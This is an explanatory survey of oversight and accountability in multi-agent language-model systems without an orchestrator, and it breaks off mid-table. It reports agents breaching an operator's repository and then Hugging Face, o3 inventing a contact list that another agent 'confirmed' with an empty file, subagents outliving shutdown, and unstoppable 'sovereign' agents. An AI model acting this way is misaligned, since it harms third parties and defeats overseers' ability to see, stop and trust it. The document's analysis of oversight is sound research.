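# Oversight and accountability in multi-agent language-model systems without a central controller

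## What oversight means when no agent is in charge

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that can affect what the others do or know. Software companies use these systems to research questions and write code, since several agents working at once can finish sooner than one. In most of these systems, a single program or agent assigns the work and collects the results, so a person can supervise the group by watching that program or agent. Others have no central controller, and their agents divide the work among themselves by sending messages or leaving notes that all of them can read. Whoever is responsible for such a system still has to see what it is doing, stop it when necessary, and establish afterwards who is accountable for the result.

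### Agents and four ways of arranging them

A large language model produces only text. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes how the model can act by writing a request to use a tool, such as a database or a payment system, which the software around the model executes and can return the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Nobody writes down the sequence of steps in advance, which makes agents useful and hard to supervise. But every tool request passes through the surrounding software, so whoever runs that software can record, delay or refuse it.

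*InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways to arrange multiple agents. Under central orchestration, one agent, the orchestrator, directs all the others and collects their intermediate results. In Anthropic's research tool, for example, a lead agent delegates to subagents that run in parallel. In a hierarchy, a top-level planner passes work to lower planners, which pass it on again. In a peer-to-peer arrangement, agents negotiate a plan by messaging each other directly, with no overall controller. With a shared message board, agents read and write to a common store at their own pace, and an agent that leaves a note need not know who will act on it.

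Real systems mix these. Some message boards have a controlling agent above them, so a board alone does not make a group decentralised. Orchestrators are still the norm. Weber reports that centrally controlled designs dominated in 2025, and Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in several industries, found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connected agents to each other on purpose. The exceptions they describe are coding tools, where a main agent starts worker agents, and chance interactions, where different employees' agents interact through a shared document, calendar or codebase. In the second case, a group without an orchestrator forms without anyone designing it.

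Speed is the main reason to remove the orchestrator deliberately. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents DeLM, a system in which coding agents pick tasks from a common queue and post their findings to a common log. On one long task, the main agent of a conventional orchestrated system spent 73% of its time waiting for its subagents. Four DeLM agents spent 2% of their time waiting and finished 5.5 times faster. DeLM was also more accurate than the orchestrated systems across the paper's four coding benchmarks, though two of them covered only ten tasks each, chosen for their length. Increasing the number of agents from two to four lowered accuracy by three to four points on one benchmark, partly because a defect in one shared result could then spread into several agents' solutions.

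### A refund, with and without an orchestrator

Suppose a shop uses three agents: one at the front desk, one that looks up orders and one that pays refunds. The shop refunds faulty goods within 30 days of delivery. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for £60 back.

In the first version, the front-desk agent is the orchestrator. It asks the orders agent for the details and learns that the shop delivered the kettle 41 days ago. It checks the date against the rule and passes the case to a member of staff instead of calling the refund agent. Its record contains every request it made and every answer it received. The front-desk agent decides at a single step whether the refund goes ahead, and a manager can halt refunds by halting this agent.

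In the second version, the three agents share a message board. The front-desk agent posts that the kettle in order 4411 arrived broken and that a refund is due. The orders agent posts that order 4411 exists, cost £60 and was paid for by card. The refund agent reads both notes and pays, although no agent has compared the delivery date with the rule. The front-desk agent has repeated the customer's claim, the orders agent has confirmed only that the order is real, and the refund agent has treated the two notes together as an approval.

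Without a central controller, there is no single log. The board holds the notes but not how the agents arrived at them, so an investigator has to collect three separate records and line them up. Reid and colleagues list the lack of a complete record as a risk even where one organisation owns every agent. There is also no single moment when the refund is decided, so the shop cannot ask a person to approve it then and has to put the check somewhere else, such as on the payment tool. The manager also has no single place to stop the process. If the manager halts the front-desk agent, its note stays on the board, and the refund agent may act on it an hour later.

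Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a fitting name, and every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching, although people told them repeatedly that there was nothing to find. Because the error spread through the file without any message, a log of messages alone would not have shown how it spread.

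An orchestrator does not guarantee the three things that the board removes. Reid and colleagues warn that subagents can keep running after someone stops the agent that started them, unless the designer makes the shutdown signal pass down the chain. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) says that central control enables oversight and offers clear points of intervention, but that it can also create a single point of failure. In the first version of the refund, if the front-desk agent misread the rule, the mistake would affect every customer.

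A system without an orchestrator can still keep a record. DeLM's common log is append-only, so an agent that finds a mistake adds a correction and cannot erase the original entry. That is a better audit trail (a record from which people can reconstruct events) than many orchestrated systems have. But the agents themselves supply everything in the log except whether each agent is running, so any finding an agent did not post is missing.

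### Three meanings of "decentralised"

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* also uses a customer-service example, and it applies "decentralized" to agents that hand a conversation to one another as peers. A triage agent passes the customer to an orders agent, which takes over the reply. Yet all of these agents run inside one company's software, and each handoff includes the latest state of the conversation. The company can still log everything and switch everything off. The handoff changes which agent makes the decisions. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes control as passing to the specialist, whereas a manager agent would have kept ownership of the reply.

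Only coordination is decentralised here. DeLM is another such case, since one operator can own all its agents and the machines they run on. The owner can remedy gaps in oversight through engineering, by recording every tool request, requiring approval for the risky ones, and keeping the means to shut down the machines.

A group can also lack a single owner. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that when different parties build agents on different models and for different objectives, there is no natural central point of control. No engineer at one company can then install a log across the whole group. Reid and colleagues distinguish groups whose owners have accepted common rules, as on a marketplace, from open environments without such rules. Common rules can require each agent to identify itself and keep records. In an open environment, each party has to contain and check every interaction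 for itself, or work with others on voluntary standards. A company can become part of a group with several owners without noticing. If the customer with the broken kettle has a personal agent write the complaint, the shop's system now includes an agent that the shop does not govern.

The third possibility is that no single party runs the infrastructure. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes "sovereign" agents that buy computing power from a decentralised network and keep their cryptographic keys inside sealed hardware. Nobody can inspect such an agent or sign in its place, not even the deployer (the person or organisation that put it to work). The paper's example is Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents hold their own digital wallets, issue tokens to pay their running costs and create successor agents. Any limit on such an agent has to be in place before launch because, according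 to the paper, none of the model providers, hardware makers and computing networks involved can stop it.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, drew a related distinction in a 2017 essay that the Foundation for Economic Education republished. He separated three questions about a system: how many computers it contains, how many people control them, and whether it behaves as one object. To test the last, he asks whether both halves would keep working if the system were cut in two. Many message-board groups would fail this test, because all their agents depend on the one board. Whoever runs the board can freeze it, which gives an overseer a way to intervene even when there is no orchestrator to halt.

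The three properties vary independently, as a few cases show.

| Case | Coordination | Owners of the agents | Infrastructure | Who can stop every agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agents under a front-desk orchestrator | Central | One | One operator | The shop |
| DeLM run by one company | None central | One | One operator | The company |
| An orchestrator that hires other firms' agents | Central | Several | Several operators | No single party; the orchestrator's owner can only stop giving out work |
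| Different traders' agents on one marketplace | None central | Many | Shared marketplace | No single party; the marketplace can only expel them |
| Sovereign agents | None central | Varies | Spread over many parties | Nobody, according to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* |

### The four tasks of oversight

Oversight is the ability of people or institutions to observe a system, judge it and intervene in time. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *The Oversight Game* (2025), uses "control" in much the same sense and includes the power to "adjust or halt" a system's behaviour. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable party to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. Together they involve four tasks: observing the system, attributing outcomes, intervening, and making someone answer for what happened.

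To observe a group of agents, people need to be able to read its messages and actions and keep up with them. Reid and colleagues describe how review gets worse as the volume grows, because people come to trust the output too much or get tired and approve it by reflex. Agents can also communicate through an unrecorded channel, which is one the audit trail does not cover. The empty file in the AI Village would have been such a channel if people had logged only the chat.

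Attribution means working out which agent, action or person caused an outcome. Reid and colleagues separate finding the agent that caused the harm from finding the person or organisation that authorised it, and one can succeed when the other fails. In the refund on the message board, the shop clearly authorised all three agents, but each agent did something defensible and the error came from the combination. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds that when agents trigger one another's actions, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) argues that, beyond some degree of autonomy, there may be no one involved and informed enough to be held responsible.

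*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) names four conditions for intervention: the reviewer must have good enough evidence to judge by, enough time to study it, the right to step in, and a practical way to change the result. The last condition is the hardest to meet in groups without an orchestrator. A kill switch, an external means of stopping agents, has to reach every one of them.

Making someone answer for a failure is partly separate from the other three. Reid and colleagues hold that each agent should have an identifiable party who is answerable for it, and they suggest assigning that duty to roles in advance, so that it does not depend on finding the one decisive actor afterwards. The shop can bear the £60 loss, explain it and cut the power without knowing which of its agents went wrong. But it cannot fix the fault without knowing that, so a rule that always makes the deployer pay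 would cover the loss and leave the next refund just as likely to go wrong.

### Claimed and verifiable control

Most of what the public hears about control over agents comes from the companies that operate them. Control is claimed when the operator says it has it, and verifiable when someone else can confirm it by a test or from a record. A claim of control may be true even if only the operator can check it.

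An example of the first occurred at OpenAI in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after the company found its agents had compromised an internal software repository, it cleared the message board they were using, patched the flaw and believed the problem was fixed. Within days the agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently did not know until Hugging Face disclosed it.

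For the second, the shop might claim that it can stop all refunds within one minute. An outside auditor could test this by ordering a stop at a time the shop does not know in advance, then asking the payment company for a list of refunds made more than one minute after the order. The result would not depend on the shop's word, because the auditor chooses the test and the payment company holds the record.

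### What each kind of evidence can show

No single method is enough to determine whether people can oversee a group of agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on systems with one owner, advises combining simulation, observation and deliberate attack, because agents that are safe individually may not be safe together.

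Theory can show what follows from stated assumptions, such as a limit on how far anyone can assign responsibility, but not whether real systems meet those assumptions. Experiments can isolate a cause. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 configurations with the same tools, prompts and computing budgets, and found that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold under a central coordinator. But the independent agents did not communicate, so the larger figure does not show how much errors would grow among peers that share a message board, and both figures come from benchmark tasks. Tests of technical designs show that an identity scheme or a logging system works as built, but not whether the agents' owners would adopt it.

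Observing open networks shows what agents do outside the laboratory, though the observer often cannot tell which actions a person prompted. A detailed incident record can prove that something is possible and show how it happened, but not how common it is. Shutdown records are even narrower, since they establish only whether a particular stop worked under the conditions of that day.

Independent investigators can check an operator's account against internal material, but only as far as the operator gives them access. After the Hugging Face hack, two staff members of METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They focused mostly on one week of events, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where noted in their report. Laws and court rulings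 can settle who must answer for an agent's actions even when nobody can reconstruct what it did, but a legal duty to control an agent does not show that anyone controls it.

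## Theoretical arguments about whether responsibility can be assigned

Long before anyone connected language models to each other, philosophers asked whether responsibility can disappear inside a group. Some focused on decisions to which many people contribute, others on machines whose behaviour their makers cannot predict. In April 2026, Haileleol Tibebu and Hewan Shemtaga drew on the debate about unpredictable machines to develop a mathematical theorem. They concluded that some groups of people and AI agents are so autonomous that no legitimate scheme can assign all the responsibility for what the group does. An error in their proof invalidates this conclusion, but some of the difficulty remains, especially where the agents have several owners.

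### Many hands and the responsibility gap

*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) named the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Thompson rejected the two usual answers, holding the people at the top responsible or holding the whole body responsible, because both distort what responsibility means. Thompson argued for judging each official personally, by whether they helped cause the outcome and whether they did so willingly. An official might answer the first test by saying that the decision would have gone through anyway, or the second by saying that nobody had passed on the relevant facts. The public then has to decide whether the excuse is good enough.

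The refund agents on the message board easily meet the causal test, since the shop would have kept its £60 if any one of them had done nothing. The test of willingness has no clear meaning for software, so it has to apply to the people who set the agents up. Without an orchestrator, responsibility also can't simply be assigned to whoever is at the top.

Thompson thought it difficult "even in principle" to say who is responsible in such cases. The philosopher Philip Pettit went further, describing a problem of no hands, in which a group is responsible for an outcome although none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that both conclusions are hasty and result mainly from the method used to reach them. They argue that having many contributors makes the analysis harder but does not show that it must fail.

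The second debate arises even with a single machine. People have traditionally held the manufacturer or operator responsible for what a machine does. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that this is no longer fair once machines learn. On his account, a person is responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can choose to act differently. The maker of a learning machine cannot predict, even in principle, what it will do, and so lacks the control that responsibility requires. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

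Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, later argued that this gap is a set of distinct problems concerning culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which is roughly the duty to prevent harm. A company could therefore compensate a victim in full and still be unable to explain what its agents did.

### Why the gap may do little harm

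Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that such gaps matter and first argues that they can occur only where everyone involved took proper care. Unpredictability does not excuse negligence, recklessness or malice. If an engineer sends out an autonomous vehicle whose movements nobody can predict, without trying to find or reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders, the engineer is to blame for the lack of care even though the accident was unpredictable. This also answers the worry that gaps would encourage carelessness, because careless people would still be to blame.

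Tibebu and Shemtaga describe Königs as holding that existing institutions can handle the remaining uncertainty. Königs argues about what is just and expects the law to follow, but this argument supplies most of what a strong institutional argument needs. A court can ask whether the deployer tested the agent, limited its spending and kept records without having to predict the agent or reconstruct its reasoning. The less predictable the agent, the more precautions the court can demand. Königs suggests that when harm happens despite proper care, it may be just to make someone pay even if it would be unjust to blame them. A legal rule could then make the deployer bear the cost, and insurance could spread it.

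This works well in the refund case. The shop omitted an obvious precaution by letting an agent pay out money without checking the delivery date. If the shop had put a date check on the payment tool and still lost £60 through some more unusual failure, it could bear the loss as it would bear the cost of a van breaking down without warning. Neither result requires finding the agent that went wrong.

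Some critics think Königs leaves out part of what people want from responsibility. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, points out that gaps can make it hard to obtain compensation, an apology or an explanation. Deterring carelessness provides none of these. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), objects to the position itself, arguing that a responsibility gap nobody needs to care about makes no sense. This objection is mostly about the word "gap", because Königs had already said that if the word means a troubling absence of responsibility, the claim would be that there are no gaps.

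Königs concedes that, in practice, people will sometimes blame the wrong party or excuse the responsible one, because nobody can say exactly how much care an unpredictable new technology requires. Königs distinguishes this difficulty in knowing who is responsible from a case in which no one is. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) makes a similar distinction, replacing the single idea of a gap with "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

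The argument is weakest for groups of agents with several owners, because Königs deliberately sets aside cases where many people contribute to a harm. In the example, one engineer designs, builds and operates the vehicle, although Königs expects some of the findings to apply more widely. Suppose five companies each test their own agent carefully and connect it to the same marketplace, where the agents together produce a harm that none would have produced alone. Each company can show that it took care over its own agent, so whether anyone was careless depends on whether someone had a duty to test the combination. On an open network, nobody may have had that duty. One reply is that connecting an agent to strangers' agents is itself a risky act that requires care. Another is that someone could volunteer to take responsibility, and *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether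 simply declaring this can close the gap. Both replies require a person or company that can pay, and it is doubtful that one exists for "sovereign" agents, which hold their own money and keys.

### The Accountability Incompleteness Theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem in *The Accountability Horizon* is meant to show that better rules cannot solve the problem in some groups. It covers loops of at least one human and at least one AI agent, in which each member influences the next and the last influences the first. In one example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, which makes a recommendation to a doctor, whose review goes back to the diagnostic model.

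Each AI agent in the model has two scores between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent does something its human supervisor would not have approved. Epistemic autonomy is the share of the uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that remains once someone knows the supervisor's beliefs. It is 0 when the supervisor's beliefs fully determine the agent's, and 1 when they provide no information about them. The theorem uses the lowest product of the two scores among the AI agents.

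A legitimate way of dividing responsibility has to satisfy four axioms:

- Attributability: a member bears responsibility for a type of outcome only if its action changed how likely that outcome was.
- Foreseeability bound: a member's share cannot be larger than the probability it could have given to the outcome, knowing what it knew and what it was about to do.
- Non-vacuity: at least one member's share reaches some fixed minimum, so that responsibility does not dissolve into tiny fractions.
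- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem also depends on three assumptions. First, each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of following human intentions and acting on its own private information. Second, a member can foresee an outcome to some degree exactly when it has some causal effect on it. Third, influence shrinks as it travels round the loop, so that the members settle into a single stable pattern. The theorem therefore doesn't cover groups whose members amplify each other's mistakes without settling, which limits its use for agents that copy each other's errors from a shared store.

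In the proof, Tibebu and Shemtaga pick an outcome that only members of the loop can affect, so by attributability nobody else can bear responsibility for it. They then claim that no member can foresee this outcome with a probability above 1 minus the autonomy product, because part of what drives the AI agents is hidden from everyone else. The foreseeability bound therefore caps each member's share of responsibility at that figure. In a loop of n members, the shares can add up to at most n × (1 − product), but completeness requires them to add up to 1. This is impossible once the product exceeds 1 − 1/n, a threshold they call the accountability horizon.

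In a loop of one person and two AI agents, where both scores are 0.9 for each agent, the product is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is above the threshold of 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Each member's share of responsibility can be at most 0.19, so the three together can bear at most 0.57, which leaves at least 0.43 unassigned.

The size of the loop has a surprising effect:

| Members in the loop | Threshold | Sum of the largest allowed shares when the product is 0.81 | Unassigned |
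|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 1.14 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 0 |

Adding three members to the loop of three removes the whole gap, even though no member's behavior becomes easier to predict. In Thompson's problem, by contrast, more contributors make responsibility harder to assign. The results differ because the first assumes that each member can hold up to a fixed amount of responsibility, so adding members raises the total the group can hold. The non-vacuity axiom limits this effect only if the minimum share is fairly high.

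### The error in the proof

The second step is mistaken because someone can foresee an outcome without having information about that particular case. Suppose the shop's agents wrongly pay nine out of ten late claims. A manager who knows that rate can foresee a wrong refund with probability 0.9, even without seeing any of the agents' reasoning or knowing anything about the particular claim. If all three members of the loop know the rate, the foreseeability bound allows each a share of up to 0.9, so the shares can easily add up to 1.

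Tibebu and Shemtaga partly recognise this in their appendix. Their proof for a pair of agents starts from an upper limit equal to the ordinary probability of the outcome plus a term that grows with the agent's information. They omit the ordinary probability when they state the result, and they do not explain why. Their proof for whole loops makes a related mistake. It counts every action an observer has no information about as one the observer would predict wrongly, but even a blind guess between two actions can be right half the time.

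The paper's own definitions also contradict the limit. Outcome types must cover every possibility, so a shop could use just two, "wrong refund" and "no wrong refund". Whatever a member knows, its probabilities for the two must add up to 1. If nobody outside the loop can change the chance of a wrong refund, nobody outside can change the chance of avoiding one, so the claimed limit applies to both. With a product of 0.81, each probability could be at most 0.19, and the two could add up to at most 0.38. The limit is therefore false in this case, and the same contradiction arises whenever there are two outcome types and the product is above 0.5.

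Someone could try to repair the proof by counting only the foresight a member has beyond the ordinary probability. But then a manager who knew the agents got nine claims in ten wrong, and let them continue, would not count as having foreseen the errors, which is nearly the opposite of what people mean by foreseeability.

The argument is stronger for rare outcomes. If a failure happens once in a thousand runs and nobody had any sign that it was coming, every member's foresight is low, and the shares cannot add up to 1 under the four axioms. But the same gap appears without AI or a loop. If a person throws a stone off a bridge with a one in ten chance of hitting a car, and it hits one, the foreseeability bound means they could bear at most a tenth of the responsibility, and nobody would bear the rest. The gap arises because the axiom limits someone's share of responsibility for a harm to the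 probability of that harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga base the axiom partly on a theory of tort law, the law of compensation for harm, in which liability depends on how likely it is that the defendant's action caused the harm. But that likelihood is judged after the event, and it would be high for a driver who clearly caused a very unlikely accident.

Another weakness of the claim that responsibility can always be assigned below the threshold is that its proof requires the members' foresight to add up to at least 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga take this condition from a legal principle about causes instead of deriving it from the model. Their simulations cannot settle whether the claim is true. Across 3,000 random groups, unassigned responsibility appeared exactly where the theorem predicted, but they calculated the unassigned amount with the theorem's own formula. They describe the simulations as a check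 of internal consistency and say that the model still has to be tested on real systems.

### Strict liability and the missing deployer

Under strict liability, a party has to pay for a harm whether or not it was careless, so the foreseeability bound is no longer a condition for payment. Tibebu and Shemtaga's "governance trilemma" allows for something similar. It states that a group can have any two of the following but never all three: autonomy above the threshold, shares of responsibility limited by causation and foresight, and full assignment of responsibility. Their example of giving up the limits is a single human overseer who is named as responsible without having affected the outcome, which breaks both the causal axiom and the foreseeability axiom. A deployer who switched the agents on did affect the outcome, so making the deployer responsible breaks only the foreseeability axiom.

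Even if the proof were sound, it would not rule out making someone pay for the harm, because the model separates shares of responsibility from remedies and none of the four axioms restricts the remedies. Joint and several liability, which Tibebu and Shemtaga cite in support of full assignment, works in a similar way, since a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. The axioms are more plausible as conditions for blame, because it does seem unfair to condemn someone for what they could not have foreseen. Königs's distinction between blaming a person and making them pay therefore greatly reduces the theorem's practical importance.

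The model also has trouble accounting for the deployer. The proof requires an outcome that nobody outside the loop can affect. According to the appendix, every loop produces one, because outsiders' actions do not change the rules by which members respond to each other. But outsiders can change what the members respond to, and whoever writes the agents' instructions, sets their spending limits or leaves them running affects everything they do. The appendix can exclude the deployer only by starting its analysis after the agents are running and treating the set-up as given.

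Once the launch counts as an action, attributability no longer excludes the deployer. In the loop of three, a deployer limited to the same 0.19 as everyone else would raise the assigned total to 0.76 and reduce the unassigned part from 0.43 to 0.24. A real deployer could often bear the entire unassigned part. Someone who has run the same agents thousands of times knows roughly how often each kind of failure happens, even if they cannot predict which run will fail. Due care requires this kind of foresight, and a deployer who never collected the figures would resemble Königs's negligent engineer.

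### Loops that contain only AI agents

The main theorem does not cover groups of agents with no person in any of their loops, and a group without an orchestrator may run that way for a long time. One of the clinical examples in *The Accountability Horizon* includes a loop with no person in it, between the treatment model and a model that allocates hospital resources, but Tibebu and Shemtaga leave this loop out when they compare the system with the threshold. They extend the limit on foresight to pairs of AI agents, but that extension has the same error. Their model also omits shared databases, and therefore message boards, which they leave for later work.

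None of the three steps of the proof relies on the human member, so the proof could also be applied to a loop of AI agents. In the clinical example, the lower autonomy product of the two models is 0.175, far below the threshold of 0.5 for a loop of two. By the theorem's standard, responsibility could then be assigned in full, but all of it would go to the two models. All four axioms could hold without any person or company having to explain the outcome or pay compensation.

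Mixed loops have a milder form of this problem. In the loop of one person and two agents, the person can bear at most 0.19, so two thirds of the 0.57 that the scheme assigns goes to software. If only people and companies can be accountable, 0.81 of the responsibility in this model reaches no human, not just the unassigned 0.43. The scheme lacks a rule that connects each agent to a person or company. Such a rule would work the same way whether or not the loop included a human, and however unpredictable the agent was.

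Dividing responsibility among the agents can still help to find the fault, and interaction between them is less of an obstacle to this than it seems. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that in a loop the effects of individual members do not add up to the total effect. This can also happen without a loop. In the refund case each agent was necessary, so each one's individual effect is the whole £60, and the three effects add up to £180. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, instead averages what each member adds over every order in which the members could join. It gives each agent a third of the £60, or £20, and its shares always add up to the total. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention the method as a possible basis for assigning responsibility to coalitions, but leave the details to another paper. Calculating it requires knowing what would have happened without each agent, which is much harder to establish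 from real logs than in an invented example.

Some traditions, such as Ubuntu and Confucian ethics, treat responsibility as collective from the start. If a group can be responsible because it caused the outcome as a whole, assigning responsibility is no longer impossible. Thompson rejected this answer, and the objection is stronger for AI agents, because a group of agents with different owners may have no shared funds, representative or fixed membership.

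### Overseeing the coordination itself

According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, no amount of transparency or auditing can restore accountability at a fixed level of autonomy. But their measure of autonomy falls as people learn more about what an agent believes, so letting people see more can solve the problem even under the theorem's own definitions. In the loop of three, lowering both agents' epistemic autonomy from 0.9 to 0.7 would reduce the product to 0.63, below the threshold, without limiting the agents' freedom to act.

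Jeremiah Bohr's *Coordination transparency*, published in *AI & Society* in January 2026, argues that rules designed for human decisions fail when an outcome emerges from coordination among machines. Such rules create "governance illusions", in which a control panel suggests that someone is in charge although no one can effectively intervene in the agents' coordination. The paper therefore proposes overseeing what passes between agents, through logs of their interactions, live monitoring of how they coordinate, points at which someone can intervene, and boundaries on what the agents may do.

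The refund on the message board supports this view. Explaining each agent's behaviour separately would produce three reasonable accounts and miss the mistake. An interaction log would reveal it afterwards by showing that the refund agent acted on two notes that didn't mention the delivery date. A boundary, such as a date check on the payment tool, would have prevented the refund without anyone having to watch.

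Live monitoring is the most demanding of the four, because someone has to know in advance which patterns are dangerous. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 13 early adopters who both build and use multi-agent systems, and describes transparency in these systems as still under-defined. A log also covers only the channels its designer thought of, as the empty file in the AI Village showed.

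A good interaction log would provide evidence for Thompson's causal test, but it would show who has to answer for the result only if it connected each agent to a responsible party. A Cooperative AI Foundation memo, based on a workshop held with the Brookings Institution in 2026, lists standard agent IDs and model registries alongside continuous monitoring and automatic containment. If one company owns the whole system, it can install these measures itself, but if there are several owners, someone has to persuade or compel the others to take part. Bohr's proposal then depends on an authority that may not exist.

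### Several overlapping authorities

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work offers a way to think about groups that no single authority can govern. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) and later books, she studied how people manage common-pool resources such as fisheries. As Tibebu and Shemtaga summarise her argument, polycentric governance can succeed where a central authority fails. In polycentric governance, several authorities share the work, with overlapping responsibilities and smaller bodies nested inside larger ones.

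Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem concerns whether responsibility can be divided among individuals under four axioms. Even if its proof were sound, it would not support their claim that central governance must fail above the threshold and that Ostrom's alternative is therefore necessary, because a single regulator could still order every deployer to pay for its agents' mistakes. The case for several authorities has to depend on practical facts about who can see and stop what.

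Conditions on an open marketplace often favour assigning responsibility. No single party can stop every trader's agents, but each deployer can halt its own, the marketplace can expel an account, a payment company can refuse a transfer, and a regulator can demand records from all of them. If the marketplace misses a fraud, the payment company may still catch it. The payment company's records can also provide an independent check on what a deployer says about its own agents.

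Overlapping oversight can create a problem of many hands among the overseers. Each may assume that another has checked, and after a failure each can blame someone else. This is less likely if the parties agree in advance who must act first and who is accountable if nobody acts. Penalties are also weaker against agents than against people who share a fishery, because a deployer whose agent is expelled can start another under a new name within minutes, whereas a fisher who loses the right to fish loses a livelihood. Expulsion works only if the marketplace can recognise the deployer behind the new agent.

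## Experiments on tracing a failure to the agent that caused it

Even when the deployer pays for a loss, someone has to find out which agent to repair. Since 2025, computer scientists have tested whether software can do this. They give it the record of a failed run, and it must identify the responsible agent and the step at which that agent made the decisive mistake. On the most widely used benchmark, the best methods of 2026 identify the right agent in about 70% of runs and the right step in fewer than half. Most of these results come from systems that left a complete, ordered record. A group without an orchestrator may not leave one.

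### Which step counts as decisive

Most later work uses the definition of a decisive mistake from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). A mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action, while leaving everything before it unchanged, would have made the failed run succeed. If several mistakes meet this counterfactual test, only the earliest counts as decisive.

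In their definition, Zhang and colleagues also adjust the later steps "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make an early, harmless slip decisive, because the adjustment would also remove the later mistakes that caused the failure. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid this problem by letting the later steps unfold as they would have after the correction.

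In the refund on the message board, the shop had delivered the kettle 41 days earlier and its limit was 30 days. The record has three steps:

1. The front-desk agent posts that the kettle arrived broken and a refund is due.
2. The orders agent posts that the order exists and cost £60.
3. The refund agent pays.

The second post is accurate, so it needs no correction. If the front-desk agent had written that a refund was due only for a delivery within 30 days, the refund agent would have looked up the date and refused. If the refund agent had looked up the date without being told, it would also have refused. Steps 1 and 3 both qualify, so the front-desk agent is at fault under the earliest-step rule.

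Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use another rule, under which the decisive step is the one that makes failure inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake and misses it, they blame that agent, because the group could still have recovered until then. If the shop had told the refund agent to check delivery dates, the refund agent would be to blame under this rule. Applying the two rules to the same record can therefore lead to blaming different agents. More evidence about the run would not settle the disagreement, because it is about who should have caught the error.

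### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, the first benchmark for the task, from 184 failed attempts to answer real-world questions. In 126 of them, a program called CaptainAgent had assembled a team of agents for that question. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs specialists such as a web-browsing agent. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the attempts. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they discussed those until everyone agreed.

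The researchers then used a language model, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o, as a judge. It named the right agent most often when it read the whole record at once, in 53.5% of cases on average. It named the right step most often when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it noticed, in 14.2% of cases on average. Random guessing, averaged the same way, would find the right step about 12% of the time. On the longest records, of 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero.

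The judges did better across many runs than on any single one. In Magentic-One, all three methods matched the human labels on which agent caused failures most often. An operator could use that to decide which agent to improve, but it would not help someone explain a particular failure.

Naming the right agent is also a fairly lenient test. Magentic-One runs involve 5.7 agents on average, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), and a judge that picks the wrong step can still name the right agent. In the paper's own test, GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of these runs but the right step in only 6.9%, so it often blamed the right agent "for the wrong reason".

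### Better methods in 2026

Later methods try to separate the original mistake from its consequences. Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and works back through the information that step relied on. It then moves forward, marking where an error entered, spread or was corrected. Separately, it looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. These searches leave at most four candidate steps, and a language model judges which repair would have prevented the failure. CHIEF, the previous best method for finding the faulty step, turns the record of a run into a layered graph of causes (*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, 2026).

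Liao and colleagues report these results on Who&When:

| Method | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | CaptainAgent teams: agent | CaptainAgent teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
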